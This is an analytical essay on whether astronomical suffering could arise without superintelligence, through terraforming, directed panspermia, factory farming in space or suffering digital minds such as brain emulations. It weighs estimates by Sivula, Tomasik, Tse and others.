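Many species produce far more young than can survive, a strategy biologists call r-selection. *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia* (Sivula, 2022) describes it as the most common way of reproducing in nature. In a stable population, each pair leaves on average two offspring that live to breed, however many eggs the female lays. Most of the others die young from hunger, disease or predators. If they are sentient, their short lives probably contain more suffering than happiness, and because these lives outnumber the long ones, suffering may exceed happiness in nature as a whole. Settlers might spread this suffering by copying such ecosystems.

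Nobody disputes that most of a large brood dies young, but people disagree about what the young feel. According to Sivula, a bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000 eggs in a season. If a female lays 10,000 eggs in each of three seasons and two of the offspring live for five years each, the other 29,998 die early. The number of seasons and the lifespan are invented for this example.

Many of the young probably die before they become sentient, as Sivula accepts, and it is unclear when tadpoles begin to feel anything, or whether they ever do. But if just 1% of the eggs produced a sentient animal, 149 sentient animals would still die young for each one that survived. This objection defeats the argument only if almost none of the young become sentient before they die, for example because frogs can suffer only once they are no longer tadpoles.

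Early deaths may also be brief. The two survivors live for a combined ten years, and the table shows the total time their sentient siblings would spend dying.

| Share of eggs that become sentient | Each death takes a minute | Each death takes an hour | Each death takes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 hours | 12 days | 10 months |
| 10% | 2 days | 4 months | 8 years |
| 100% | 3 weeks | 3.4 years | 82 years |

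The two adults' ten years of tolerable life could easily outweigh five hours of dying, but could hardly outweigh 82 years of it. A fish can swallow a tadpole in seconds, while starvation may take days, so the answer depends on how the young usually die. It also depends on how they live. If 10% of the young became sentient and lived for a week on average, they would have about 57 years of experience between them, nearly six times as much as the two adults. Whether they spend most of that time feeding or starving could matter more than their deaths.

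Other writers think wild lives are good on the whole. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, a draft paper, considers the view that the pleasure a fish takes in eating makes up for the early deaths of most of her siblings. It replies that people disagree about how much pleasure would offset such deaths, that some think no amount can offset extreme agony, and that the evidence for a surplus of pleasure is weak. It also gives an evolutionary reason to expect suffering on any planet where animals evolve. Pain steers animals away from injury and predators, and there is evidence that punishment guides behaviour more effectively than reward.

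That reasoning explains why animals can feel pain better than it explains how often they feel it. If pain is an effective deterrent, healthy animals mostly avoid it, although a starving hatchling can't. Sivula treats whether suffering dominates in nature as an open question, which seems right given how much the result for the frog depends on the assumptions.

Spreading wildlife could be an s-risk even if wild animals' happiness outweighs their suffering. It would stop being one only if wild animals suffered very little, either because few are sentient or because their suffering is mild.

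### Terraforming with animals

*Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) cites an estimate that terraforming would take at least thousands of years. Suffering could begin as soon as settlers released the first sentient animals, since the animals would not have to evolve there first.

Settlers would have some choice about which animals to release. Crops need soil microbes, and some need pollinators, but settlers wouldn't need animals such as bullfrogs. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* accepts that a biosphere could support people while having far fewer early animal deaths than Earth's, but finds no evidence that settlers would be likely to try to build one. Settlers might want fish to catch and birds to watch. Species that lay thousands of eggs would also be convenient, because they could fill an empty lake fastest.

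It is uncertain whether anyone will terraform a planet. The same draft lists advocates from Carl Sagan in 1961 to DeBenedictis and colleagues in 2025, and researchers who doubt it is achievable. A commenter on *wild animal welfare in the far future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects terraforming to be rare because O'Neill cylinders (large rotating habitats in space) would be easier to build. Settlers could put parks and ponds in a cylinder, but would have more control over the animals there than on a planet.

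Spreading wildlife to Mars alone would not be enough for an s-risk, since even another billion years of wildlife on Earth would add only two and a half times the suffering in Earth's history. To cause a thousand times the suffering in Earth's history within a billion years, settlers would need about 400 planets with as many animals as Earth, so they would have to terraform planets around other stars.

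### Sending microbes instead

Directed panspermia means deliberately sending living organisms to other planets. Sivula thinks people could do it before they could settle space on a large scale, because a robotic probe doesn't have to keep a crew alive. The most detailed proposal is the Genesis project of Claudius Gros, a theoretical physicist in Frankfurt.

*Developing Ecospheres on Transiently Habitable Planets* (Gros 2016) proposes seeding planets that stay habitable for a few hundred million to about two billion years. Life might not have time to become complex there on its own. On Earth, the ancestor of all organisms with complex cells lived about 1.8 billion years ago, and most groups of animals appeared only about 540 million years ago. A probe that delivered both bacteria and single-celled organisms with complex cells could give evolution a head start of about three billion years.

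*Why planetary and exoplanetary protection differ* (Gros 2019) describes how the journey might work. An array of lasers would push a craft of a few tonnes to 1,000 kilometres a second, about a three-hundredth of the speed of light. At that speed, it would take about 1,300 years to reach the nearest star and 30,000 years to reach a star 100 light-years away. The craft would brake gradually with a magnetic sail, a superconducting loop with a radius of 50 kilometres and a mass of 1.5 tonnes. The loop's magnetic field would push against the thin gas between the stars. The electronics would have to repair themselves, because cosmic rays would damage them throughout the voyage.

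On arrival the probe would go into orbit and look for signs of life. An on-board AI would decide whether to proceed, because thousands of years after the launch there might be nobody on Earth listening for a request for instructions. If the probe detected higher life forms, it would not seed the planet. Otherwise a robotic laboratory would choose suitable microbes from a database of genomes and build them. A small electromagnetic gun would then fire them backwards out of orbit in tiny capsules, perhaps over several centuries.

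Engineers have not yet built most of this. In 2016, Gros expected biologists to be able to synthesise a wide range of organisms from scratch within a few decades. None of the steps obviously needs a superintelligence. The on-board AI would have to make hard decisions about an unfamiliar planet, but only within one narrow field.

Gros expects the microbes to settle into a stable ecosystem within a few thousand years of seeding. Animals like those on Earth would need oxygen. Photosynthesis releases it, but Earth's rocks absorbed nearly all of it for a very long time. In the best case, oxygen might build up within 10 to 100 million years. On most planets it would probably build up only after a few billion years, "if at all", and many of his targets don't stay habitable that long.

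Gros later proposed targets that might avoid this delay. Many planets around red dwarfs, the smallest and most common stars, may have lost oceans of water early on and kept the oxygen from that water. So much oxygen might prevent life from starting but allow introduced life to survive. Nobody knows yet whether such planets exist, and animals would have to evolve there too.

Directed panspermia therefore reaches the threshold for an s-risk much less reliably than terraforming with animals would. Within 100 light-years, Gros expects at most a few dozen planets suitable for his original plan. If 36 of them each held Earth's number of vertebrates for a billion years, the total would be 90 times the suffering in Earth's history, well short of a thousandfold. A thousandfold excess would require 400 such planets. If only one seeded planet in 10,000 ever produced such animals, because the microbes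 usually died out or never evolved into anything sentient, about four million planets would have to be seeded.

The two routes also differ in whether anyone could intervene. People living on terraformed planets could stop releasing animals or try to help those already there. Gros describes his probe as "launch-and-forget", and any animals might appear long after the civilisation that sent it had gone.

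### Why terraforming might be a "moot point"

Tomasik thinks that terraforming may be a "moot point" for catastrophic risks. He expects human-level digital intelligence to take at most a few hundred years to develop, while terraforming would take thousands. Digital minds don't need air or soil, so they could spread through space before anyone finished terraforming a planet. They could also use far more of a star's energy than plants and animals do, which would make wildlife a small part of any suffering that followed.

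If people gave up all such digital minds along with superintelligence, biological settlers would have thousands of years to terraform planets and a reason to do so, although they might still prefer rotating habitats.

But Tomasik's reasoning depends on human-level intelligence, not superintelligence. Under the narrower definitions in the proposed bans, emulations of ordinary people might remain legal, and they could settle space without terraforming anything. His point would then still hold under relinquishment. It stops applying only if the ban also covers human-level digital minds, or if nobody manages to build them.

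This argument was always weaker against directed panspermia, because the people who favour panspermia don't want the planets for themselves. Tomasik thinks panspermia is probably the bigger problem in the long term. Relinquishment might make panspermia more likely, because enthusiasts would have more time to launch probes and more unused planets to send them to. The expected suffering of wild animals in space could then rise even as the danger from superintelligence disappeared.

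### The suffering that continues on Earth

Wild animals on Earth will go on starving and being eaten whether or not anyone builds superintelligence or leaves the planet. Sivula estimates that Earth will stay habitable for at most another 3.5 billion years. If their populations stay at today's size, wild vertebrates would add nearly nine times the historical total of suffering in that time. That is a vast amount of natural suffering, but not an astronomical one if the threshold is a thousand times the historical total.

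People may reduce wild animal suffering on Earth unintentionally, as cities and fields replace habitats, or they may try to reduce it deliberately. *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable* examines two gene-editing proposals and finds that nobody could justify them without models that predict their effects on ecosystems and animal welfare. More advanced technology might eventually make better interventions possible. This suffering is the same in futures with and without superintelligence, unless superintelligence would have changed Earth's wildlife.

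Some people object to the case against spreading life by arguing that if wild lives are so bad that nobody should create more of them, people should also exterminate the wildlife that already exists. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* calls this the "logger argument" and replies that one can condemn parents who conceive a child they intend to abandon without wanting to kill orphans. This reply works for anyone who thinks killing is wrong in itself. A utilitarian who believes most wild lives are bad has to base any objection to extermination on its side effects, such as how it would change human attitudes.

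### Who wants to spread life, and who objects

Supporters of directed panspermia mostly value life for its own sake. On the Genesis project's page at Goethe University Frankfurt, Gros suggests an aesthetic motive, that life may simply be something to admire. *a longtermist case for directed panspermia*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, calls seeding a "biotic hedge" against a disaster that wipes out all life on Earth. Centauri Dreams' *The Ethics of Directed Panspermia* describes a paper by Christopher McKay, Paul Davies and Simon Worden on using interstellar comets to carry life.

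Sivula bases the philosophical case for seeding on four claims: life could last much longer elsewhere than on Earth, it is valuable in itself, it may be rare in the galaxy, and humanity may destroy itself before spreading it. He nevertheless concludes that people should refrain until they know more about wild animal suffering. Sandberg, in *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, reaches a similar conclusion from a study he wrote with the ethicist Asher Soryl. They agree that people should wait, although one leans towards biocentrism, which values life itself, and the other towards welfarism, which values only how living beings fare.

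Tomasik is more pessimistic and puts the chance that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it reduces at about 70%, though that figure covers digital minds as well as animals. In an essay on terraforming and panspermia, he asks whether future people should look for more compassionate alternatives before they create new ecosystems. But he advises people who share his concern not to fight space settlement, because they would probably lose. He would rather bargain with its supporters for limits, such as an agreement not to spread wildlife.

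Such an agreement would have to bind almost everyone who could launch a probe. Sandberg expects that small nations and rich individuals will be able to afford seeding very soon, so a few enthusiasts could go ahead even if most people preferred to wait. Existing rules offer little protection. The Outer Space Treaty tells states to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds, and the international guidelines on planetary protection are mainly meant to protect Earth and the scientific study of alien life. Gros argues that the scientific reason hardly applies to planets that a probe would take millennia to reach. He proposes calling off the mission if the probe finds life, which would protect organisms already living on the planet but not the animals that might evolve from the microbes a probe delivers.

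## Would factory farming spread to other planets?

Settlers would not need wild animals, but they would need food, and most people on Earth eat animals. If settlers took factory farming with them, the amount of suffering would depend mainly on how many people lived in space and how many animals they kept per person.

### How many animals people farm now

Farmers slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*, which uses data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. This was 1.85% more than in 2023, while the human population grew by only 0.87%. Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* points out that the UN data leave out some deaths, such as those of the male chicks that egg producers kill.

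The UN records fish by weight, so researchers have to estimate how many individuals the tonnage represents. Fishcount, a project that makes such estimates, puts the number of farmed fish killed in 2022 at 133 billion, with a range of 86 to 181 billion. Its figure for farmed crustaceans is 630 billion, with a range of 310 to 950 billion. Rethink Priorities gives midpoint estimates for the most numerous groups:

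| Group | Killed in a year | Alive at any time |
|---|---|---|
| Chickens raised for meat | 76 billion | 10 billion |
| Fish | 134 billion | 223 billion |
| Shrimps | 440 billion | 230 billion |
| Black soldier fly larvae and mealworms | 472 billion | 38 billion |

The number of animals alive at once matters more for suffering than the number killed, because farmed insects live for about a month while many fish live for more than a year. Adding the fish to roughly 24 billion land animals gives about 2.5 × 10^11 farmed vertebrates alive at once, or 30 for each person, which is 2.5 times the number assumed above for a settled planet. A thousand planets with as many farmed animals as Earth would therefore take 160 million years, instead of 400 million, to match the suffering in Earth's history. That is still far too slow for an s-risk.

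The insect figure is the least certain, ranging from 51 billion to 2.6 trillion, and it could soon be out of date. Investors had put almost $2 billion into insect farming by mid-2024, but more than a third of that went to companies that have since closed or entered restructuring, according to Rethink Priorities' *Investments into insect farming*. Even so, the report's median projection is that producers will have the capacity to kill 3.9 trillion larvae in 2030.

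### Yip Fai Tse's estimate

Yip Fai Tse, who studies the ethics of animal farming, has tried to estimate how many animals people will farm in the future. He started with the number slaughtered each year around 2017, which was 172 billion vertebrates (80 billion land animals and 92 billion fish) and 1.26 trillion invertebrates (260 billion shrimps and 1 trillion insects). He divided these by a population of 7.6 billion and multiplied by an average life of 72.4 years to get about 1,600 vertebrates and 12,000 invertebrates per human lifetime. The latest counts would give about 2,000 and 10,000.

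He then multiplied these numbers by the number of human lives the future might hold and by a guess at how much farming would persist. For the guess, he chose the level of farming he thought most likely, as a share of the 2017 level, and multiplied it by the probability he gave it. In a settled solar system, he thought the most likely level for vertebrates was 10% of the 2017 level and gave that a 10% chance, so his expected share is 1%. The calculation for vertebrates is:

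5 × 10^25 lives × 1,600 vertebrates per life × 1% = 8 × 10^26 vertebrates

One of the eight totals in Tse's table, 8 × 10^27, is ten times too high. The other seven follow from his inputs. The table below gives all eight, with the error corrected.

| Region people settle | Human lives | Share of 2017 farming, vertebrates | Vertebrates killed | Share of 2017 farming, invertebrates | Invertebrates killed |
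|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 1.1 × 10^14 | 15% | 2.6 × 10^16 | 50% | 6.6 × 10^17 |
| Solar system | 5 × 10^25 | 1% | 8 × 10^26 | 10% | 6 × 10^28 |
| Milky Way | 2.5 × 10^34 | 0.5% | 2 × 10^35 | 2.5% | 7.5 × 10^36 |
| All galaxies within reach | 5 × 10^45 | 0.05% | 4 × 10^45 | 0.5% | 3 × 10^47 |

The shares are not based on data. Tse calls his numbers guesstimates and would like other researchers to refine them or start again. His method also counts only the level of farming he considers most likely. Including a 1% chance that settlers would farm vertebrates at the full 2017 level would alone have doubled his total for the solar system.

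The human populations come from Newberry. For Earth, he assumes 11 billion people per century for a million years. For the solar system, he multiplies 2 × 10^19 people by 25 million centuries, the average of a wide range of possible lifespans for a civilisation there. This gives 5 × 10^26 lives, ten times the number Tse uses.

Newberry's population figures for space assume that settlement succeeds, and he invites readers to multiply them by their own probability that it will. Tse mistakenly says the figures already include this probability. The missing factor of ten might be an unstated 10% chance of settlement, or it might be a slip. Using Newberry's own product, the total for the solar system becomes 8 × 10^27 vertebrates, which happens to be the number Tse printed. At a 1% chance of settling the solar system this fully, the expected total falls to 8 × 10^25.

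Tse's total for the Milky Way has a bigger problem, because it uses Newberry's incorrect figure for the galaxy's capacity. With the corrected capacity of 10^30 lives per century, Tse's method gives about 2 × 10^41 vertebrates, a million times his total.

### How little farming would be enough

If people stay on Earth, Tse's estimate comes to less than a millionth of the suffering in Earth's history, assuming each farmed vertebrate lives about a year and suffers as much as a wild one. If they fill the solar system, there would be so many people that even a little farming would be enough for an s-risk.

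Newberry's 2 × 10^19 people, living around the Sun for 2.5 billion years, would live 5 × 10^28 person-years in total. The threshold of a thousand times the suffering in Earth's history is 4 × 10^25 vertebrate-years. This population would pass it if they kept more than one farmed vertebrate for every 1,250 people throughout that time. People today keep about 30 each, so a society in which nearly everyone had given up animal products could still pass the threshold. If everyone farmed as people do now, they would pass it in about 70,000 years.

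Under the smaller estimate of 10^16 people around the Sun, farming has more room to shrink. Over the same 2.5 billion years, each person would need to keep 1.6 vertebrates, about a twentieth of the present number. Farming at Tse's most likely level, a tenth of that in 2017, would be enough, but it would take more than a billion years.

Counting invertebrates makes it harder for farming to qualify as an s-risk. It roughly doubles the number of farmed animals alive today, but it multiplies the historical total by ten thousand because wild insects are so numerous. To qualify, the larger population would need about 8 farmed animals per person, well below today's 60 or so. The smaller population would need 16,000 per person, which is hardly possible unless insect farming grows enormously.

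### Farm animals in plans for space

Planners have included livestock in space settlements for decades. In his 1974 paper *The Colonization of Space*, the physicist Gerard O'Neill expected one hectare of farmland to feed 143 people, each with 3,000 calories and 52 grams of usable protein a day, with much of the protein coming from poultry and pork. The soil scientist Richard Bradfield had told O'Neill that planting several crops a year in the Philippines had produced enough food for 72 people per hectare, about half O'Neill's figure, with cuttings left over to feed livestock. In 1977, Thomas Heppenheimer described how settlers in similar habitats might raise fish, rabbits, sheep and laying hens.

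Current research focuses on smaller animals. The Deep Space Food Challenge, a competition run by NASA and the Canadian Space Agency, gave awards to four insect-farming projects and one fish-farming project. Lunar Hatch is a project to take fish eggs to the Moon and raise the fish there. The geologist Kevin Cannon has proposed feeding a million people on Mars partly with insects.

Most of these projects aim to feed a small crew or an early colony, so they are weak evidence of what a civilisation of 10^16 people would eat. But they show that scientists looking for efficient food in space still consider animals. Because fish and insects are so small, each kilogram of food also requires many more animals than it would with larger livestock.

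The main argument against farming animals in space is that they always eat more calories and protein than they provide as food. A chicken eats 1.7 to 2 kilograms of feed for each kilogram it gains. Some farmed fish need less than a kilogram, but only because the feed is dry and their bodies contain a lot of water. In an early settlement, growing feed would take up scarce space, water and labour, so it would make more sense to eat plants, or protein from algae and fungi.

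Importing meat would not work everywhere either. Well-packaged dried food might keep for 5 to 7 years after launch, while a return trip to Saturn's moons could take more than a decade with current engines. People that far away would have to produce their own food, though it need not come from animals.

This argument is strong for the first settlements but much weaker for later, richer ones. People still grow coffee and cocoa, although a kilogram of either causes more carbon emissions than a kilogram of chicken or pork. A civilisation that captured a large share of the Sun's output would have enough energy to produce feed for chickens.

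The first settlers' eating habits might last, however. These settlers would probably be unusually enthusiastic about technology, and such people may be more willing to eat unfamiliar meat substitutes. If they founded a culture without livestock, their descendants might never start farming animals. But the same openness could also make them more willing to eat insects. And a civilisation might need thousands of years to fill the solar system, so the founders' tastes might not last that long.

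Farms on Earth suggest that scarcity would not lead settlers to take good care of their animals, as some people hope. Farmers have reduced the cost of meat by crowding animals together and breeding chickens that grow twice as fast as they did in the 1950s. A farmer short of space has good reason to keep animals alive until slaughter, but not to give them room to move.

One advocate who has written about factory farms in space is about 75% certain that they will eventually be technically and commercially feasible, if people settle space at all. This estimate is a personal judgement with no model behind it, and it assumes that people remain biological. Even if such farms become feasible, people might not build them, and the same writer considers a future with factory farms in space only slightly more likely than one without them.

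### Cultivated meat

Cultivated meat, grown from animal cells in tanks, could replace most farming if it became cheap and people wanted it. In a 2020 analysis commissioned by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, David Humbird concluded that the cost of production facilities and cell nutrients would always make it too expensive. Animal cells grow slowly and have to stay sterile, so a factory needs many sterile tanks to match the output of a chicken farm, which doesn't need sterile conditions.

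The industry's progress since then has not proved Humbird wrong. Singapore allowed the sale of cultivated meat in 2020 and the United States in 2023, but producers still sell very little of it, and several US states have since banned it. But "always" is a strong claim about a technology that people could improve for thousands of years. The equipment and nutrients may become much cheaper, and a rich enough society could pay for expensive meat anyway. Humbird's analysis is therefore weak evidence about a civilisation around the Sun, though it is good evidence about the coming decades.

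The same technical progress could also make animal farming cheaper. Farmers already use sensors and machine learning to detect disease, predict growth and keep more animals in the same space. Cultivated meat saves the energy that an animal spends on growing bones and moving around. This could save a lot of energy for beef but little for shrimps, which need less than two kilograms of feed for each kilogram they gain. Cultivated meat might therefore replace cattle but not the fish, shrimps and insects that make up most farmed animals.

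Liquids and gases behave differently in very low gravity, which makes it hard to grow cells in tanks. A rotating habitat might solve both this problem and the problem of breeding livestock.

If cultivated and ordinary meat were both cheap, people would choose the one they preferred. *Intergalactic Torture Chambers*, an essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, cites a finding that only about 13% of people in the United States and Britain would prefer cultivated meat. It also notes that people often come to trust a technology once it exists, so present attitudes are a poor guide to future ones.

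The essay's guess is that there is an 80% chance that someone will develop cultivated meat that works, and a 70% chance that it would then displace factory farming, so the chance of both is 56%. Another writer accepts the 80% but gives only a 40% chance that such meat would then make up most of what people eat, which lowers the combined chance to 32%. There is little evidence for either the 70% or the 40%.

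### Animals kept for other reasons

A good substitute for meat would not end every kind of animal farming. Tse is most worried about farming animals for their organs. Companies are modifying pigs so that surgeons can transplant their organs into people, and some scientists are trying to grow fully human organs inside animals. He says this possibility alone made him double his probability that vertebrate farming will continue on Earth, and multiply his probability for space by five.

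Organ farming would need far fewer animals than meat production. If each person needed one pig's organ per century, and each pig lived for six months, there would be one pig alive for every 200 people. That would still pass the threshold with a population of 2 × 10^19, but not with 10^16. A civilisation with such advanced medicine might also grow organs without pigs, and patients would have good reason to prefer an organ made from their own cells.

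People also farm animals for decoration. Chinese producers sold 5.35 billion ornamental fish in 2018. Tse estimates that silk producers worldwide killed at least 25 billion silkworms that year. The figure is a minimum because it assumes that every worm produces as much silk as the most productive breeds. Silk is one of the least efficient fibres to produce, yet people buy more of it as they get richer. These examples are good evidence that people don't always abandon a practice because it is inefficient, but weaker evidence that there would be severe suffering in space, since an aquarium fish may live quite well and it is uncertain whether silkworms can suffer.

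### Would settlers change their minds?

Settlers might stop farming animals because they came to think it was wrong. Books and recorded speeches could still reach them from Earth, although the delay would rule out ordinary conversation. A message between Earth and Mars takes between three and more than twenty minutes each way, and messages to Jupiter's moons take longer. Some advocates worry that distance would make persuasion harder, but people on different continents persuaded one another to abolish slavery when letters took weeks to arrive. Distance is a more serious obstacle between stars, where an answer could take decades.

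The abolition of slavery is also the usual example of moral progress, and it may not have been inevitable. *Intergalactic Torture Chambers* draws on the philosopher William MacAskill, who argues that slavery was profitable and still growing when campaigners ended it. The British government spent about 40% of its annual budget compensating slave owners. If moral arguments could end slavery, they might also end factory farming, but only if people make them successfully.

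The evidence from farming is mixed. According to the essay, about 50 full-time activists have changed how companies treat hundreds of millions of animals a year, but the total number slaughtered keeps rising.

Growing wealth may improve animal welfare less than one might expect, because people may not pay for large improvements even if they become cheap. Eggs account for roughly 0.1% of the world's economic output, and cage-free eggs cost about 20 to 40% more to produce. Moving every hen out of a cage would therefore cost less than 0.05% of world output, yet even rich countries have not finished doing it after two decades of campaigning.

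In a large civilisation, moral progress would also have to be almost complete to prevent astronomical suffering. Suppose that 2 × 10^19 people lived in settlements of equal size for 2.5 billion years, and that one settlement in every 37,500 farmed as people on Earth do now. The total suffering would reach a thousand times that in Earth's history, even if nobody else kept any animals. A shared ban on factory farming could prevent this, but only if someone could enforce it everywhere.

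### If the settlers are digital

Tse accepts that his estimate depends heavily on whether future people are biological. In a postscript from January 2022, he credits Rohin Shah with pointing out that digital people would have little reason to raise animals for food. Tse suggests digital people might still use animals to extract resources from planets, but machines would almost certainly do this better.

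The strongest reason to doubt Tse's figures for space is probably that a star could support far more digital people than biological ones, so digital settlers would probably take most of its energy and leave little for farms. Tse replies that biological humans would hardly matter in such a future either, so anyone who ignores farmed animals for this reason should ignore human welfare too. That may be right, but it doesn't make the farms more likely.

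Like Tomasik's argument about terraforming, this caveat loses its force only in a future without human-level digital minds. The settlers would then need food, and the only remaining caveat to Tse's estimate would be that people might never settle the solar system on that scale.

Even if emulations of ordinary people settled space, some biological communities might survive among them, much as the Amish have kept their way of life in a modern country. About 5 × 10^14 people who farmed as people do now would pass the threshold over 2.5 billion years, and they would need less than a thirty-thousandth of the Sun's energy.

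Relinquishment could increase the expected number of farmed animals in space, because it might remove the competitors most likely to take the energy that biological settlers would need to farm. It might also remove a technology that could help end animal farming. But biological people would have to fill the solar system first, which would probably take them much longer than it would take digital people.

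## Could people create suffering digital minds without superintelligence?

By the estimates above, digital minds running on 1% of the Sun's output would match the suffering in Earth's history within five months if each suffered as much as an average wild vertebrate. Relinquishment would remove that danger only if nobody could build a suffering mind without superintelligence, or if the ban also covered such minds.

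### Feeling without general intelligence

There is little reason to think that sentience requires general intelligence, since sentience apparently evolved long before general intelligence did. Mice and hens probably feel pain, and perhaps fish do too, though none of them can follow an argument. Conversely, chess programs beat every human player, but hardly anyone thinks they feel anything.

*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska et al., 2024) also distinguishes sentience from consciousness, the capacity for any subjective experience, such as seeing red. Theorists disagree about whether a being could be conscious without being able to feel good or bad. If so, a conscious computer might still be unable to suffer.

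The proposed bans on superintelligence do not cover sentience. If computers can feel pain at all, a developer could obey a ban and still build a system with a mouse's intelligence and capacity for pain.

### Which theories let a computer suffer

Computational functionalism holds that the right kind of computation is enough for experience, whatever hardware performs it. The philosopher David Chalmers supports this with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that pass on exactly the same signals. The person would still behave normally and insist that burns hurt. Chalmers finds it implausible that the feeling could fade without the person noticing. Critics can reply that no chip could do everything a neuron does, since a neuron is also a living cell that has to feed and repair itself.

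That reply leads to biological essentialism, the view that only living things can be conscious. Some of its supporters think consciousness depends on particular materials in the brain, while others think it depends on processes such as metabolism. On this view, simulated pain would not hurt anyone.

Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives a third answer. It ties consciousness to the physical cause-and-effect structure of the hardware, and an ordinary processor has very little of the right structure, however faithfully its software imitates a brain. Chips physically wired like neurons might have enough.

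| Theory | Brain model on ordinary chips | Brain model on neuron-like chips | Living neural tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational functionalism | Could suffer | Could suffer | Could suffer |
| Integrated information theory | Could not | Might | Might |
| Biological essentialism | Could not | Could not | Might |

No experiment has settled which theory of consciousness is right. Someone who gives functionalism only a 10% chance would still have to take digital suffering seriously, because there could be far more than ten times as many digital minds as farmed or wild animals.

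### Whole brain emulation

The most direct way to build a mind that can suffer is to copy one. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behaviour, from a simulation, which only has to reproduce the behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make one up.

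Emulation has three stages. Researchers first record the activity of neurons in living animals. They then preserve a brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph them with electron microscopes. Software traces every neuron and connection in the images to produce a wiring diagram, or connectome. Finally, the researchers write equations for the neurons and synapses, adjust them until the model's activity matches the recordings, and connect the model to a real or virtual body.

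Researchers have complete connectomes for a tiny worm and for the adult fruit fly, whose brain has about 140,000 neurons. The largest volume of mouse brain they have densely reconstructed is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole. The largest human sample is the same size, roughly a millionth of a human brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

Larger simulations exist, but they fill the gaps with guesses. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on 14,000 graphics processors, according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The model took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. Another team simulated a mouse cortex with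 nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic*. Stanford researchers plan to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data they will collect over five years, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts that it is feasible or useful.

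Brain mapping is quickly getting cheaper. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $7 billion to $21 billion in human proofreading alone. Asimov Press now suggests about five years and $100 million, because researchers can swell brain tissue until light microscopes can resolve it, label each neuron with its own colour, and let AI do most of the tracing. At the same cost per neuron, a human connectome would cost about $120 billion. A rich civilisation that wanted cheap workers could afford that, though it is a lot for a research project.

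But a connectome shows only which neurons connect, not how each one behaves. Light scatters so much in brain tissue that microscopes can see individual cells only in the top millimetre or so of a living mouse's brain, and nobody expects to record a whole mammalian brain neuron by neuron soon. Researchers would therefore have to infer function from structure. Encouragingly, the size of a synapse in the mouse cortex predicts its strength. Researchers also don't know which details an emulation must include. Zanichelli and colleagues list hormones, supporting cells and the chemicals that alter how neurons respond, and most current models leave these out.

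These problems are hard, but solving them looks like ordinary science that needs many measurements, better microscopes and a great deal of money. Narrow AI already does much of the tracing, and a ban on superintelligence could still allow it. Asimov Press considers it plausible that people reading in 2026 will live to see the first emulated human brain. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, so that forecast depends on the effort growing much larger.

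An emulation might also suffer long before it was good enough to be useful. The simpler models that Zanichelli and colleagues analyse can't form lasting memories, but people with severe amnesia still feel pain. Researchers also have good reasons to build models of sick brains. The team behind the mouse cortex wants to recreate Alzheimer's disease and epilepsy in it, and Asimov Press mentions digital experiments in mental health. If a faithful model of a depressed brain were conscious, it would presumably be depressed, and researchers would want to run it many times.

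### Simulated animals and game characters

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and looking for food beside a flickering model of its brain. Eon's chief executive announced that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly". Eon also plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

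*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that the company Eon joined two existing programs, a simplified model of the fly's whole brain and a mechanical model of its body. When the virtual fly touched sugar or gathered dust, the program stimulated the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. The brain model then ran for 15 milliseconds, and the program translated the activity of a few hand-picked neurons into commands such as "walk forward" or "groom". Prebuilt controllers for walking and grooming moved the legs. A short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could have produced much the same video.

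Lifelike behaviour is poor evidence that a program contains anything like an animal's brain. In *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026), a team at the University of Washington deliberately demonstrated this by connecting a worm's wiring diagram to a fly's body and training a neural network to translate between them. Although worms have no legs, the creature walked like a real fly.

Video games seem fairly unlikely to create suffering minds, because a studio that wants a wounded deer to look as if it is in agony can animate the agony, which is much cheaper than simulating a deer's brain. Characters would become a concern if studios used brain models or learning systems to make them behave more convincingly in situations that no designer had foreseen. Computing power would not be an obstacle for small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a single modern graphics chip could run a fly's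 brain and that a mouse's would need a small cluster. But it is doubtful whether even real flies suffer, and nobody has emulated a mouse.

### Learning systems with pain-like signals

Pain teaches animals to avoid harm. Reinforcement learning does something similar for software. The program tries an action, receives a number called a reward, and changes itself so that actions with high rewards become more likely. A negative reward works as a punishment. AI companies already train their leading models partly in this way, so unlike emulation, this route needs no new invention. It is hard to find out whether any of these systems feels anything.

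A reward probably wouldn't hurt a program just because the number is negative. Suppose a program gets 0 for each correct move and −1 for each mistake, in a task with a fixed number of moves. If the programmer adds 1 to every reward, the program gets 1 and 0 instead. The best strategy stays the same, and the program can learn it equally well. If negative rewards were painful in themselves, adding 1 would have removed the pain.

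Perhaps suffering depends on whether a result is worse than the program predicted. Many learning algorithms calculate that difference, and some neurons in animal brains signal a very similar one. If so, adding a constant to every reward wouldn't prevent suffering, because the predictions would rise too. But very simple programs also calculate this difference, including one that played backgammon in the 1990s, and few people believe it suffered. So suffering must require something else, such as a lasting bad state that takes over the system's attention and that the system tries to escape.

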